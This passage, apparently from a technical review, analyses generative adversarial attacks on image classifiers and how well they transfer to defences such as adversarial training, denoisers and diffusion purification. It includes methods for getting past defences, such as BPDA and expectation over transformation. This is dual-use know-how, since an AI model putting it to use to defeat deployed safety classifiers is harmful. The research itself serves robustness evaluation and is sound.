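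On undefended classifiers other than the surrogate, one could hardly tell the three generators apart. On the defended Inception-ResNet-v2 they differ by more than 40 points. Near-perfect transfer between ordinary classifiers therefore says little about what happens when the target has a defence. Nor is it a matter of having more training images, or images closer to the test set, since the generator trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs did worse than the one trained on paintings. Only the paintings generator clearly beat the per-image attack on all three defended classifiers, and the comics generator lost to it on all three. (Slight smoothing of the output raised the paintings generator's scores to between 76% and 85%.)

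Six years later, Wu and colleagues tested dSVA on defences from the same period. They described generative attacks on defences as unexplored, although AdvGAN and CDA had both already been tested against defended classifiers. Two of their six classifiers, both with ensemble adversarial training, match the 2019 targets, and the test images came from the same 2017 competition. With a budget of 10, the version of dSVA trained on both DINO and MAE had fooling rates between 52.5% and 89.1%. On the first defended Inception-v3 it reached 68.2%, close to the paintings generator's rate with a budget of 16.

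In the same experiment, Wu and colleagues retrained CDA on several surrogates with the same loss and budget, which gives good evidence of how the choice of surrogate affects transfer. CDA's fooling rate against that defended Inception-v3 was 16.4% with VGG-19 as the surrogate, 38.6% with ResNet-152, 41.1% with DenseNet-169 and 54.0% with a vision transformer. The per-image attacks all used the vision transformer as their surrogate, and the best of them reached 36.2%.

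All 15 fooling rates that Wu and colleagues report for the defended Inception-v3 are whole-number multiples of 1/917. The classifier must therefore have labelled 917 of the 1,000 test images correctly before the attack, and the fooling rate covers only those. This is stricter than counting every error. The same arithmetic gives between 890 and 997 correct images for four of the other classifiers, but only 138 for the last, an EfficientNet trained with AdvProp. An ImageNet classifier that gets 86% of unaltered photographs wrong was probably not running properly, perhaps because of a mistake in preparing the images. dSVA's highest rate, 89.1%, was against this classifier and represents 123 of 138 images. Without it, dSVA's rates range from 52.5% to 88.1% and average about 70%.

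In a separate 2019 comparison on 5,000 other ImageNet photographs, the paintings generator, again with a budget of 16, increased the error of the same three defended classifiers by only 33 to 39 percentage points. The increases were larger on the competition images, even after accounting for prior errors. The defended Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2 mislabel only about 8% and 4% of those images without an attack, so success rates of 69.3% and 64.8% correspond to increases of about 61 points each, compared with 34 and 33 on the 5,000 photographs. The choice of test images seems to matter a great deal, unless the two comparisons used generators saved at different stages of training.

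The comparison on 5,000 photographs shows progress since the first generators. With the same surrogate and budget, the 2017 generator of Poursaeed and colleagues increased the error by only 4 to 5 points.

### Stronger adversarial training

Ensemble adversarial training uses examples from quick one-step attacks. Classifiers trained on examples from iterative attacks are much harder to fool. Naseer and colleagues ran the cleanest test of this difference in 2021, when they tried their targeted generator, TTP, on ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. They trained the generator against either an ordinary ResNet-50 or a group of four ordinary ResNets, with a perturbation budget of 16. An attack succeeded if the classifier chose the target class, and they averaged the success rate over ten target classes with 49,950 photographs each.

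| Changes the target learned to resist | Generator from ResNet-50 | Generator from four ResNets |
|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Euclidean length up to 0.1 | 45.4% | 75.0% |
| Half a brightness level per pixel | 4.6% | 14.2% |
| Euclidean length up to 0.5 | 2.0% | 7.6% |
| One brightness level per pixel | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The architecture is the same in every row, so the fall from 97.0% to 0.6% comes only from how the classifiers were trained. The attacker could change each pixel by 16 levels, while the best-defended network in the table was trained only on changes of one level. Training the generator on a group of surrogates helped a lot against the weakest defence and very little against the strongest.

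Other kinds of robust training offered less protection. TTP still moved 73.1% of images into the target class on a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which mixes randomly altered copies of each image, and 30.2% on one trained only on restyled images. Both methods make a classifier less sensitive to noise and texture, but neither trains it on adversarial examples.

TTP's figures are for targeted attacks, and an image that misses the target class may still be mislabeled. For untargeted attacks, the most informative results are in an appendix to the dSVA paper, where Wu and colleagues tested eight more recent robust classifiers. They raised the budget from 10 to 16 because none of the attacks would have transferred well enough at 10 to compare. The second column below shows the share of the 1,000 images that each classifier labels correctly without an attack, inferred from the percentages as before.

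| Robust classifier | Correct before attack | dSVA, both surrogates | dSVA, DINO only | Best per-image attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 59% | 19.2% | 20.9% | 12.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 61% | 19.6% | 19.5% | 12.0% |
| ViT-B | 72% | 21.4% | 23.9% | 17.7% |
| Swin-B | 82% | 24.4% | 26.3% | 19.2% |
| XCiT-S12 | 85% | 22.3% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| ViT-S with ConvStem | 85% | 14.8% | 16.0% | 11.5% |
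| ConvNeXt with ConvStem | 87% | 12.1% | 12.8% | 8.9% |
| ConvNeXt-v2 and Swin-L mixed | 93% | 12.0% | 11.7% | 10.5% |

Wu and colleagues give dSVA's average transferability here as 17.04%, pooled over three versions of the attack. The version with both surrogates averages 18.2%, the one with DINO alone 19.1%, and the one with MAE alone 13.8%. Adding MAE to DINO clearly improved transferability on most of the older defences (from 66.1% to 79.0% on one Inception-v3, for instance), but on these classifiers it reduced it slightly, if anything. Wu and colleagues suggest that features describing overall shape, which DINO supplies, matter more when the target is a robust classifier with smooth decision boundaries.

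Their main explanation for dSVA's success is less well supported. They argue that adversarial training may make a classifier's features more resilient, but that the classifier still needs the same essential features to recognise anything, so an attack that destroys those features will get past the defence. This fits the results for the older classifiers, but the eight recent ones still correctly labelled 76% to 88% of the images they had recognised without the attack, even though the attack had a larger budget than before. Either the recent classifiers use different features, or the perturbation no longer destroys the features they use.

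The two classifiers with the lowest transfer rates are also the two most accurate (second column of the table). Their low rates therefore aren't just a by-product of poor accuracy, which can make a robust classifier appear hard to attack.

### Five defences in one benchmark

These experiments used different surrogates, budgets or measures. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests several attacks and defences under common conditions, with 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images, a budget of 16 and ResNet-50 as the default surrogate. Its success rates include errors the classifiers already made before the attack.

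The benchmark has five defences. HGD is a denoiser trained by comparing the classifier's internal features for the cleaned and original images, rather than their pixels. NRP is another purifying network, trained without labels. The others are DiffPure, randomised smoothing, and a classifier that uses a fast form of adversarial training published in 2020.

Wang and colleagues list seven attacks as generation-based: CDA, LTP, dSVA, GE-AdvGAN, ADA, DiffAttack and FAP. ADA is a generator that is also designed to divert the classifier's attention and vary its own perturbations. DiffAttack and FAP appear from their descriptions to optimise each image separately, so they are not generators in the usual sense. The basic iterative version of FGSM, a per-image attack that transfers poorly, is a useful baseline.

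| Attack | Undefended Inception-v3 | HGD | NRP | DiffPure | Randomised smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 98.8% | 97.3% | 69.8% | 26.0% | 29.4% | 41.1% |
| CDA | 95.9% | 94.8% | 70.8% | 32.5% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| dSVA | 89.3% | 72.7% | 15.3% | 46.9% | 33.2% | 42.5% |
| GE-AdvGAN | 79.8% | 73.5% | 59.8% | 45.3% | 36.0% | 41.2% |
| ADA | 75.9% | 1.4% | 32.2% | 26.3% | 27.9% | 38.4% |
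| DiffAttack | 47.1% | 39.0% | 59.2% | 34.3% | 39.7% | 45.7% |
| FAP | 46.4% | 25.4% | 66.9% | 21.4% | 28.6% | 41.8% |
| Iterative FGSM | 17.7% | 5.9% | 42.3% | 8.7% | 26.2% | 39.7% |

HGD barely hinders LTP and CDA, which do about as well against it as against an undefended Inception-v3, but it stops ADA almost completely. ADA's score of 1.4% also means that HGD's classifier makes very few mistakes of its own on these images, so the high scores against HGD are almost entirely due to the attacks.

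The attacks rank differently under NRP purification, which leaves CDA and LTP with about 70% success but cuts dSVA to 15.3%, well below even iterative FGSM. It isn't clear why LTP and dSVA differ so much, since both work by disturbing internal features. In the 2021 tests of TTP, Naseer and colleagues found that NRP protected against targeted generators better than JPEG compression or median blur at budgets up to 16, but its protection weakened quickly as the budget grew. Median blur worked better at larger budgets but greatly reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

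Against DiffPure, dSVA does best, followed by GE-AdvGAN. LTP is close to the bottom, although it is the strongest generator against HGD and on undefended classifiers. The best choice of generator therefore depends on the defence used in testing. Wang and colleagues recommend testing on a range of architectures and defences, and their figures support this.

### Subtracting the errors that were already there

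In the last column of the table, iterative FGSM scores about as well as the generators, although it hardly transfers to anything else. Most of the errors in that column were probably there before the attacks.

Wang and colleagues' success rates don't separate errors caused by the attack from those the classifier makes without one, but one can estimate the latter from the dSVA paper. For the robust ResNet-50 in their appendix, Wu and colleagues cite the same 2020 training method as the one cited for the benchmark's classifier, and both papers appear to use the same 1,000 competition images. All 15 of the ResNet-50's fooling rates are multiples of 1/606, so it must label 606 of the images correctly and 394 incorrectly, a clean error of 39.4%.

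Subtracting that from the benchmark's scores leaves very little.

| Attack | Error under attack | Estimated increase in error |
|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 45.7% | 6.3 points |
| dSVA | 42.5% | 3.1 points |
| CDA | 42.1% | 2.7 points |
| FAP | 41.8% | 2.4 points |
| GE-AdvGAN | 41.2% | 1.8 points |
| LTP | 41.1% | 1.7 points |
| Iterative FGSM | 39.7% | 0.3 points |
| ADA | 38.4% | −1.0 points |

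The estimate assumes that the two papers used the same or very similar trained weights, which the matching citation and images don't guarantee. The benchmark's data support the estimate. If the clean error is 39.4%, attacks that don't transfer should score near that value, and the benchmark's weakest per-image attacks score between 39% and 40%. ADA's negative value is consistent with this because a perturbation can accidentally correct a few wrong labels.

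A bigger problem is that the two papers disagree about dSVA. In Wu and colleagues' test, dSVA changed 119 of the 606 correct labels (19.6%). That would increase the error by up to 11.9 points, about four times the 3.1 points in the benchmark with the same budget. The benchmark's dSVA generator may be weaker. On VGG-16, it succeeds on 90.3% of images with a budget of 16, while Wu and colleagues report 96.8% with a smaller budget of 10. Differences in image resizing or the classifier's weights could also contribute. These results suggest that dSVA increases this classifier's error by between 3 and 12 points.

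Correcting for clean error also changes the order of the defences. LTP increases DiffPure's error by roughly 17 points or more and the adversarially trained classifier's by about 2, even though its raw score is lower against DiffPure (26.0%) than against adversarial training (41.1%). The DiffPure estimate is based on several attacks that score below 9% against it, which means its clean error on these images can't be much higher than that. For randomised smoothing, where the lowest score of any attack is about 26%, the same rough method gives increases of 2 to 10 points for the five generators.

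Targeted attacks avoid the problem almost entirely, because a classifier with 1,000 classes rarely picks the attacker's chosen class by mistake. Wang and colleagues tested three targeted generators: TTP, M3D and AIM. M3D trains against two classifiers at once and penalises disagreement between them, while AIM takes an image of the target class as an additional input.

| Targeted generator | HGD | NRP | DiffPure | Randomised smoothing | Adversarial training |
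|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTP | 57.8% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| M3D | 80.2% | 3.5% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| AIM | 30.3% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Adversarial training is now the strongest defence against every generator, and HGD is by far the weakest. This ranking matches the corrected untargeted scores but not the raw ones.

Two of the benchmark's per-image attacks transfer to the adversarially trained classifier far better than any generator. OPS, which computes gradients over many randomly transformed and perturbed copies of an image, scores 60.9%, about 21 points above the estimated clean error. DRA, which first fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images more closely, scores 70.8%, about 31 points above it. OPS also reaches 45.2% in the targeted test, where the generators get 0.2% at most. Both attacks start from an undefended ResNet-50,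 so the weakness seems to lie in the generators, or in the surrogates and losses their designers used, rather than in a general failure of attacks to transfer. DRA's result suggests trying a generator with a fine-tuned surrogate.

### One result, several headlines

Wu and colleagues' test on the robust ResNet-50 is a convenient example of how much the measure matters. The classifier mislabels 394 of 1,000 images before the attack, and dSVA changes another 119 from right to wrong. If none of the earlier errors disappear, then:

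- the error rate under attack is (394 + 119) / 1,000, or 51.3%;
- the success rate among images that were correct before is 119 / 606, or 19.6%;
- the increase in error is 119 / 1,000, or 11.9 points.

For the same 1,000 images, an attacker could report that dSVA defeats a robust classifier more than half the time, while a defender could report that the classifier withstands the attack four times out of five.

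Reported gains can also mislead. The CDA paper claims an average absolute gain of 86.5% over the best per-image attack on adversarially trained classifiers, but 86.5% is the relative gain. The smoothed paintings generator averages 81.7% and the per-image attack 43.8%, so the absolute gain is about 38 points, which is still a large improvement.

The perturbation budget has an even larger effect on how well the same attack works. On the 5,000 photographs, the paintings generator increased error by 33 to 39 points at a budget of 16 and by 70 to 72 points at a budget of 32. The same doubling raised the targeted success of TTP's four-ResNet generator against the most robust ResNet-50 from 1.2% to 34.2%. However, a budget of 32 lets every pixel change by up to an eighth of the full brightness range, which is hard to call imperceptible.

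Fooling rates also depend on which defences are tested. The main text of the dSVA paper reports rates of 52% to 89% on six defended classifiers and presents dSVA as able to evade defences. The appendix reports rates of 12% to 24% on eight more recent classifiers, at a larger budget. The older classifiers were a reasonable choice for comparison with earlier work, since other transfer studies had used them. But most of them rely on defences from 2016 to 2018, and a defender choosing a robust classifier today would start from something closer to those in the appendix.

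## Why adversarial training weakens transferred generators

A generator trained against one ordinary ImageNet classifier can fool almost every other ordinary one, yet it changes few of the labels that a recent adversarially trained classifier assigns. Three explanations treat this as a failure of transfer. The two kinds of classifier may rely on different features, the generator may learn fine local patterns that barely affect robust classifiers, or the surrogate it was trained against may be less robust than the target. A robust classifier may also make fewer errors within the perturbation budget, in which case part of the drop in attack success would remain even if the attacker had full access to the classifier. These explanations overlap, and more than one can be true.

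### Different features

The most direct evidence from a generator comes from *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*. Naseer and colleagues trained a CDA generator on paintings against an ordinary Inception-v3 and measured its success after different numbers of epochs, or full passes through the training images. They attacked two versions of Inception-ResNet-v2, one ordinary and one with ensemble adversarial training, using a perturbation budget of 16. With more epochs, success rose against the ordinary version and fell against the defended one. The two targets share an architecture, so their training must explain the difference.

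Naseer and colleagues conclude that ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers rely on different features. They think that training the generator for longer pushes it towards perturbations that the defended classifier has already learned to resist. This explanation fits ensemble adversarial training particularly well, since that defence trains on examples generated from other classifiers. It less obviously applies to PGD training, which uses examples generated from the classifier itself.

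Because of this result, they trained their generators for ten epochs for ordinary targets but stopped early for defended ones and kept the best generator. They presumably needed some feedback from a defended classifier to choose when to stop, so their success rates on defended targets may be slightly higher than an attacker with no access to such a classifier would get.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) explains transfer by distinguishing robust features, which still predict the label after a small adversarial change, from non-robust features, which predict it on normal images but can be reversed by such a change. Classifiers trained separately on similar data tend to learn similar non-robust features, so an attack on those features transfers between them. In the paper's experiments, one network's adversarial examples transferred most often to the architectures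 that learned most from that network's non-robust features. Adversarial training discourages a classifier from relying on non-robust features. A generator trained on an ordinary classifier may therefore use its perturbation budget on features that matter little to the defended one.

Wu and colleagues' dSVA results provide a further check, because DINO's features mostly capture shape and MAE's capture more texture. Generators trained on each network alone fooled an ordinary Inception-v3 about equally often. On a version with ensemble adversarial training, the DINO generator succeeded 54.1% of the time and the MAE generator 32.4%. Across the whole paper, the DINO generator did better on 6 of 12 undefended classifiers and on all 14 defended ones. Adversarial training evidently makes attacks on texture less effective, but these results don't show whether the classifier stops using texture or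 just becomes less sensitive to small changes in it.

### Fine local patterns

The epoch experiment could also mean that the defended classifier resists fine detail, whichever features it belongs to. According to the supplement to the CDA paper, the generator's early outputs are smoother than its later ones, which contain strong local patterns.

Naseer and colleagues tested this by smoothing the output of already trained generators with a 3-by-3 Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its eight neighbours. They then clipped the result to the budget of 16. The table gives success rates without and with the filter.

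| Target classifier | Generator trained on paintings | Generator trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Inception-v4 | 99.7% → 98.5% | 99.1% → 95.4% |
| Ordinary Inception-ResNet-v2 | 99.8% → 97.6% | 97.5% → 90.5% |
| Ordinary ResNet-152 | 98.9% → 93.6% | 98.1% → 91.8% |
| Defended Inception-v3, first version | 69.3% → 85.2% | 55.4% → 78.6% |
| Defended Inception-v3, second version | 74.6% → 83.9% | 60.5% → 78.4% |
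| Defended Inception-ResNet-v2 | 64.8% → 75.9% | 36.4% → 68.9% |

The contrast is clearest between the two versions of Inception-ResNet-v2, where applying the same filter to the same ImageNet generator lowered success by 7 points against the ordinary version and raised it by more than 32 points against the defended one. The table omits the comics generator because its smoothed scores on the defended classifiers are identical to those of a per-image attack elsewhere in the paper, probably because of a copying error. Larger filters, which smooth more, reduced success against both kinds of classifier.

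The test has a complication. CDA's generator outputs a whole image, so the filter also blurs the photograph. If W is the filter and ∗ means applying it, the change to the image before clipping is

W ∗ G(x) − x = W ∗ ( G(x) − x ) + ( W ∗ x − x )

The first term is the smoothed perturbation and the second is ordinary blur. Some of the gain could come from the blur. Filtering only the perturbation would separate the two effects.

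Smoothing also helps against stronger adversarial training, but much less. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested many attacks on two ResNet-50 classifiers, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. Two of these were per-image attacks, DI-FGSM, which randomly resizes the image at each step, and TI-FGSM, which, judging by its listed settings, does the same but also smooths the gradient. At a budget of 16, DI-FGSM succeeded on 94.6% of images with the ordinary classifier and 12.1% with the robust one, while TI-FGSM succeeded on 83.5% and 15.6%. The direction is the same as in the CDA experiment, but the gain on the robust classifier is only 3.5 points. Fine detail may therefore explain little of the loss against this classifier, even if it explains much of the loss against the older defences.

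*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov et al., 2026) makes a broader case for smooth perturbations. Its per-image attack changes the compressed code from which a Stable Diffusion component reconstructs the picture, and small changes to that code mostly produce broad, gradual changes in the pixels. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack averaged 86.5% success on four vision transformers, compared with 72.8% for the best competing attack, and it gained up to 34.3 points against purification. It is hard to say how much of this comes from smoothness, because the attack also averages over random resizings and crops, and some pixels may exceed the perturbation budget, which it enforces with a penalty instead of clipping.

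Nakka and Alahi found that LTP repeats nearly the same pattern on every image, but RobustBlack gives little support to the idea that such repetition makes generators fail against robust classifiers. RobustBlack tested a universal perturbation, the extreme case of repetition. At a budget of 16, its success fell from 70.8% on the ordinary ResNet-50 to 9.9% on the robust one. The success of MI-FGSM, a standard per-image attack, fell just as steeply, from 88.8% to 10.5%.

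### A surrogate less robust than its target

Djilani and colleagues designed *RobustBlack* to test whether black-box attacks that seem strong against ordinary classifiers also work against modern defences. They ran 13 attacks on ImageNet, nine that rely on transfer and four that query the target, mostly with a budget of 4. The tables list nine defended classifiers, although the abstract mentions eight defences. The classifiers range from a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training to large transformers that combine it with heavy data augmentation. With ordinary surrogates, most attacks succeeded on more than 40% of images against the ordinary ResNet-50, but none reached 17% against the robust one, and the pure transfer attacks all stayed below 3% there.

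Averaged over all attacks, replacing the ordinary surrogates with robust ones raised success on four robust targets by about 6.5 points and lowered success on the ordinary ResNet-50 by 35.2 points. For attacks that use a single surrogate, the ordinary and robust surrogates were both a WideResNet-101-2, so the architecture stayed the same. The table shows some of the results, with the ordinary surrogate first.

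| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-18 | Robust Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 51.6% → 16.0% | 1.0% → 12.4% | 0.5% → 8.9% |
| GHOST | 49.4% → 18.0% | 1.1% → 14.2% | 0.5% → 8.2% |
| LGV | 87.4% → 81.3% | 2.2% → 2.8% | 1.1% → 1.6% |
| Universal perturbation | 7.1% → 0.7% | 0.8% → 0.8% | 0.2% → 0.3% |
| TREMBA | 89.6% → 67.5% | 4.1% → 10.6% | 1.3% → 4.4% |

GHOST and LGV both make several variants of the surrogate before they attack. GHOST randomly rescales some of the surrogate's internal connections, while LGV trains it further at a high learning rate and saves the weights along the way. From the same robust network, GHOST produced variants that kept an average accuracy of 51.5% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks with full access to the model. LGV's variants had an accuracy of 0%. LGV had in effect destroyed its surrogate's robustness, and it gained almost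 nothing from starting with a robust network. This is good evidence that the surrogate's robustness matters, not just its architecture or original training.

Djilani and colleagues also compared the classifiers' gradients on 1,000 images. The gradients of robust targets were closer in direction to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different. This mechanism should apply to generators too, because the surrogate affects a generator's update only through its gradient.

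Other studies agree that robust surrogates work better against robust targets, but disagree about ordinary targets. *Defense That Attacks* adversarially trained 36 architectures and tested a selection of them using a per-image attack with a budget of 16. The table gives the targets' average accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

| Surrogate | Robust targets | Ordinary targets |
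|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Each column compares attacks on the same targets, so errors present before the attack cancel out. Robust surrogates lowered accuracy by an extra 35 points on robust targets and an extra 6 on ordinary ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) also reports better transfer from robust to ordinary classifiers, and suggests that robust features are more universal. If ordinary classifiers use both robust and non-robust features, and robust classifiers mainly use robust ones, an attack on robust features should affect both types of classifier, while an attack on non-robust features should affect only ordinary classifiers.

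The opposite result in *RobustBlack* may come from its smaller budget. A change of 4 levels often fails to fool even the robust surrogate, which leaves little to transfer. The surrogate's degree of robustness may also matter, since Djilani and colleagues point out that similar earlier work used surrogates that were only slightly robust by current standards.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to generators, because TREMBA is the only attack in *RobustBlack* that uses one. TREMBA trains a generator on several surrogates, then queries the target to search for a better input to the generator, using about 4,000 model calls per image, so its results don't measure transfer alone. Switching to robust surrogates raised its success on the four robust targets by 2.4 to 6.5 points, but the switch also changed the number and architecture of the surrogates. Robust surrogates probably help other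 generators against robust targets too, though the size of the gain may differ.

### Fewer errors within the budget

Even an attacker with full access to a robust classifier can't fool it on every image. At a budget of 4, AutoAttack succeeded on 43.8% of images against the robust ResNet-50 and on 26.0% against Swin-L. A generator retrained on either classifier could hardly do much better, so poor transfer doesn't explain all of the remaining failures.

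The transfer gap and the amortisation gap make it possible to separate these causes. By definition, the two gaps add up to the difference between the best per-image attack and the generator carried over unchanged. It follows that

100% − carried-over success = ( 100% − best per-image success ) + amortisation gap + transfer gap

The term in brackets covers images on which even the best attack finds no error. Of the three terms, only the transfer gap needs to be explained by features, fine patterns or mismatched surrogates.

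The following split of RobustBlack's results treats AutoAttack as the best per-image attack and TREMBA with ordinary surrogates as a rough stand-in for a transferred generator.

| Robust target | AutoAttack success | TREMBA success | No error found | Both gaps together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 4.1% | 49.5% | 46.5 points |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 3.6% | 56.2% | 40.3 points |
| ViT-S with ConvStem | 34.8% | 1.5% | 65.2% | 33.2 points |
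| Swin-L | 26.0% | 1.3% | 74.0% | 24.7 points |

TREMBA succeeded on 89.6% of images against the ordinary ResNet-50. If adversarial training had removed some errors and left the others as easy to exploit as before, TREMBA should have succeeded on roughly 90% of the 43.8% of images that AutoAttack can still change, or 39% of all images. It actually succeeded on 3.6%. Of the 86-point fall, about 46 points reflect the lack of errors and 40 the two gaps. For Swin-L, the lack of errors accounts for about 64 of 88 points, although that comparison also involves a change of architecture.

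*RobustBlack* doesn't include a retrained generator, so its results don't show how many of the 40 points come from each gap. Its per-image attacks suggest that most come from the transfer gap. MI-FGSM runs a new search for every image, so it loses nothing to amortisation, but with an ordinary surrogate it succeeded on only 0.5% of images against Swin-L. A robust surrogate raised this to 8.9%, about a third of AutoAttack's success rate with full access.

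All these figures are for a perturbation budget of 4. Most generator papers use 10 or 16, and attacks can fool a robust classifier on more images at those budgets. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the per-image attack DRA fooled an adversarially trained classifier on many such images, but the generator LTP failed on nearly all of them.

### Shared perturbations in theory

There is a mathematical reason to expect that some perturbations fool both an ordinary and a robust classifier. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved it under three assumptions:

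- A function g produces the images from a list of random numbers z with a standard normal distribution, and g is smooth, so a small change to z makes only a small change to the image.
- The two classifiers f and h disagree on at most a share δ of these images.
- No class is too common. The share of images that f assigns to any one class, plus δ, is at most one half.

The probability that a random image has a perturbation v of length at most η that changes the answers of both classifiers is then at least

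1 − √(π/2) · exp( −ω⁻¹(η)² / 2 ) − 2δ

Here ω describes the smoothness of g. If g never stretches distances by more than a factor L, then ω⁻¹(η) is simply η/L.

The proof uses the fact that, in a high-dimensional normal distribution, almost every point lies within a short distance of any region that contains at least half of the probability. For each class, Fawzi and colleagues consider the region where neither classifier chooses that class. The third assumption makes this region large enough that most images of the class are close to an image that neither classifier assigns to that class. The difference between the two images is the shared perturbation.

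The 2δ term comes from images on which the classifiers disagree before any perturbation. The proof has to discard these images, and it counts each one twice, once under the class f assigns and once under the class h assigns. For perturbations of length 2L, the bound is 0.83 with δ = 0, 0.73 with δ = 0.05, and 0.03 with δ = 0.4. Adversarial training tends to increase δ because it lowers accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Fawzi and colleagues, an ordinary Wide ResNet had an error rate of 3.9% and an adversarially trained one 16.0%. The two must therefore disagree on at least 12.1% of images, so the bound is at most 0.59.

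A guarantee that shared perturbations exist doesn't help a generator find them. Suppose one classifier changes its output when the first of two pixel values rises by 1, and another changes its output when the second rises by 1. Raising both values fools both classifiers. But a generator trained on the first classifier receives a gradient only for the first pixel, so its training doesn't lead it to change the second. The theorem also allows a different v for every image, chosen with knowledge of both classifiers.

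The guaranteed perturbations may also be too large for the attack's budget. For CIFAR-10, the related bound for a single classifier guarantees only that a quarter of images have an adversarial perturbation no longer than 10% of the image's length. A budget of 8 allows a perturbation of about 6% of the length of a mid-grey image. Real photographs also may not satisfy the smoothness assumption. Fawzi and colleagues note that if a very smooth, high-dimensional model described them, small perturbations would fool people too.

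### Whether robust classifiers need the same features

Wu and colleagues argue that dSVA gets past adversarial training by destroying features that every classifier needs, a claim that goes beyond the theorem. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) provide some indirect support in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They found that non-robust features are useful to classifiers trained with labels but of little use to networks that learn by comparing views or filling in hidden patches, as DINO and MAE do. A generator trained on DINO and MAE may therefore depend less on shortcuts specific to labelled training and more on features that many classifiers share.

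But Li and colleagues also found that self-supervised networks trained on robust features were still largely non-robust under AutoAttack. Networks that use the same features can differ in how easily an attack disturbs them. For example, an ordinary and a robust classifier might both recognise a car by its wheels, but a change of 16 levels might hide the wheels only from the ordinary one. That would explain why dSVA changed so few labels on the most recent robust classifiers, even if those classifiers do need the same features.

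## Retraining with full access to the defended classifier

An attacker who has the defended classifier's weights can retrain the generator directly on it, starting from either the old generator's weights or random ones. The training loop stays the same, but the gradient that reaches the generator changes. If the defence cleans each input with a function T before the classifier f labels it, the chain rule splits the classifier's part of the gradient in two:

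∂L/∂x′ = ( ∂L/∂T(x′) ) · ( ∂T(x′)/∂x′ )

The second factor measures how the cleaned image changes when a pixel of the attacked image changes. With some defences, this factor takes a lot of computation to calculate or is misleading. Adversarial training doesn't affect it, but leaves fewer classifier errors for the generator to find.

### Adversarially trained classifiers

Adversarial training changes only the classifier's weights, so there is no T. The attacker replaces one frozen network with another, and if the architecture is the same, each update takes as much computation as before.

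In *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019), generators lowered the accuracy of a PGD-trained network by at most 5%, even when they were trained on that same network. The paper attributes this to the network being too robust for the generators to learn much from it. The paper's own defence, which trains the classifier against a generator, was less robust, and one generator cut the classifier's accuracy from over 90% to 53%.

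*Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) also includes a generator in the classifier's training to save time. In such schemes, the defender keeps retraining the generator because every update changes the classifier.

### Denoisers and compressors

A denoiser is a neural network too, so the attacker can freeze it, place it between the generator and the classifier, and backpropagate through both. This doesn't work for defences with non-differentiable steps such as rounding. A common workaround, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the real defence in the forward pass but uses the gradient of a simpler function in the backward pass. Often that function is the identity, which treats the defence as if it left the image unchanged.

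Attacks that use exact gradients can be far more effective than those that approximate them with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a classifier protected by a purifier called DISCO was 47.2% under BPDA and 0% under an attack that differentiated through the purifier.

The opposite also happens. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested defences that compress each image and then reconstruct it. Hyperprior is an ordinary learned compressor, and HiFiC is a related one trained to fill in realistic detail. The table gives a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy behind each compressor, under per-image attacks with a budget of 8.

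| Compressor | No attack | Compressor's own gradient | Identity | Gradient of a trained copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 78.7% | 3.2% | 0.02% |
| HiFiC | 61.5% | 6.7% | 32.2% | 8.0% |
| JPEG | 70.3% | 5.2% | 10.0% | 0.2% |

(JPEG has no gradient of its own, so the attack used a smoothed version of it. The attack with a trained copy ran for 100 steps and the others for 10, which gives the last column an advantage.)

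Hyperprior's own gradient was useless for attacking it, so a test that used only that gradient would have made the defence look perfect. Treating Hyperprior as the identity function when computing the gradient broke the defence almost completely. For HiFiC, however, the identity was the least effective of the three gradient choices. A generator is trained with the same gradient that these attacks use, so a retrained generator that fails is weak evidence for a defence unless the researchers have also tried other gradients.

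### Randomised defences

Some defences process the same image differently each time, for example by adding fresh noise. A gradient from one run may then suit that run only. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) uses a method called expectation over transformation (EOT), which attacks the average over the defence's random choices t. Applied to the loss, it gives

∇ E[ L(f(t(x′))) ] = E[ ∇ L(f(t(x′))) ] ≈ (1/m) · Σ ∇ L(f(tᵢ(x′)))

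where the sum runs over m random draws. In generator training, the generator makes x′ once, the defence and classifier process it m times, and the attacker averages the m gradients before passing the result back through the generator.

The evidence on how large m should be comes from per-image attacks. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, accuracy under attacks with a per-pixel budget stopped falling at about m = 5 draws, although the paper used 20 by default. A generator may need fewer draws than PGD, because PGD keeps only the sign of each gradient value, so a little noise can reverse a pixel's step. A generator's update averages over a batch of images, and later updates use new draws, so even m = 1 gives the right direction on average. Whether a smaller m saves computation overall depends on how many extra updates the noisier gradients require.

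### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purifiers are random and very deep. DiffPure's usual CIFAR-10 setting takes 100 denoising steps, each a full pass through a large network, and ordinary backpropagation has to store the intermediate values of every step. According to *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025), tracking gradients through only five steps of a 2 GB diffusion model can take up to 25 GB of memory.

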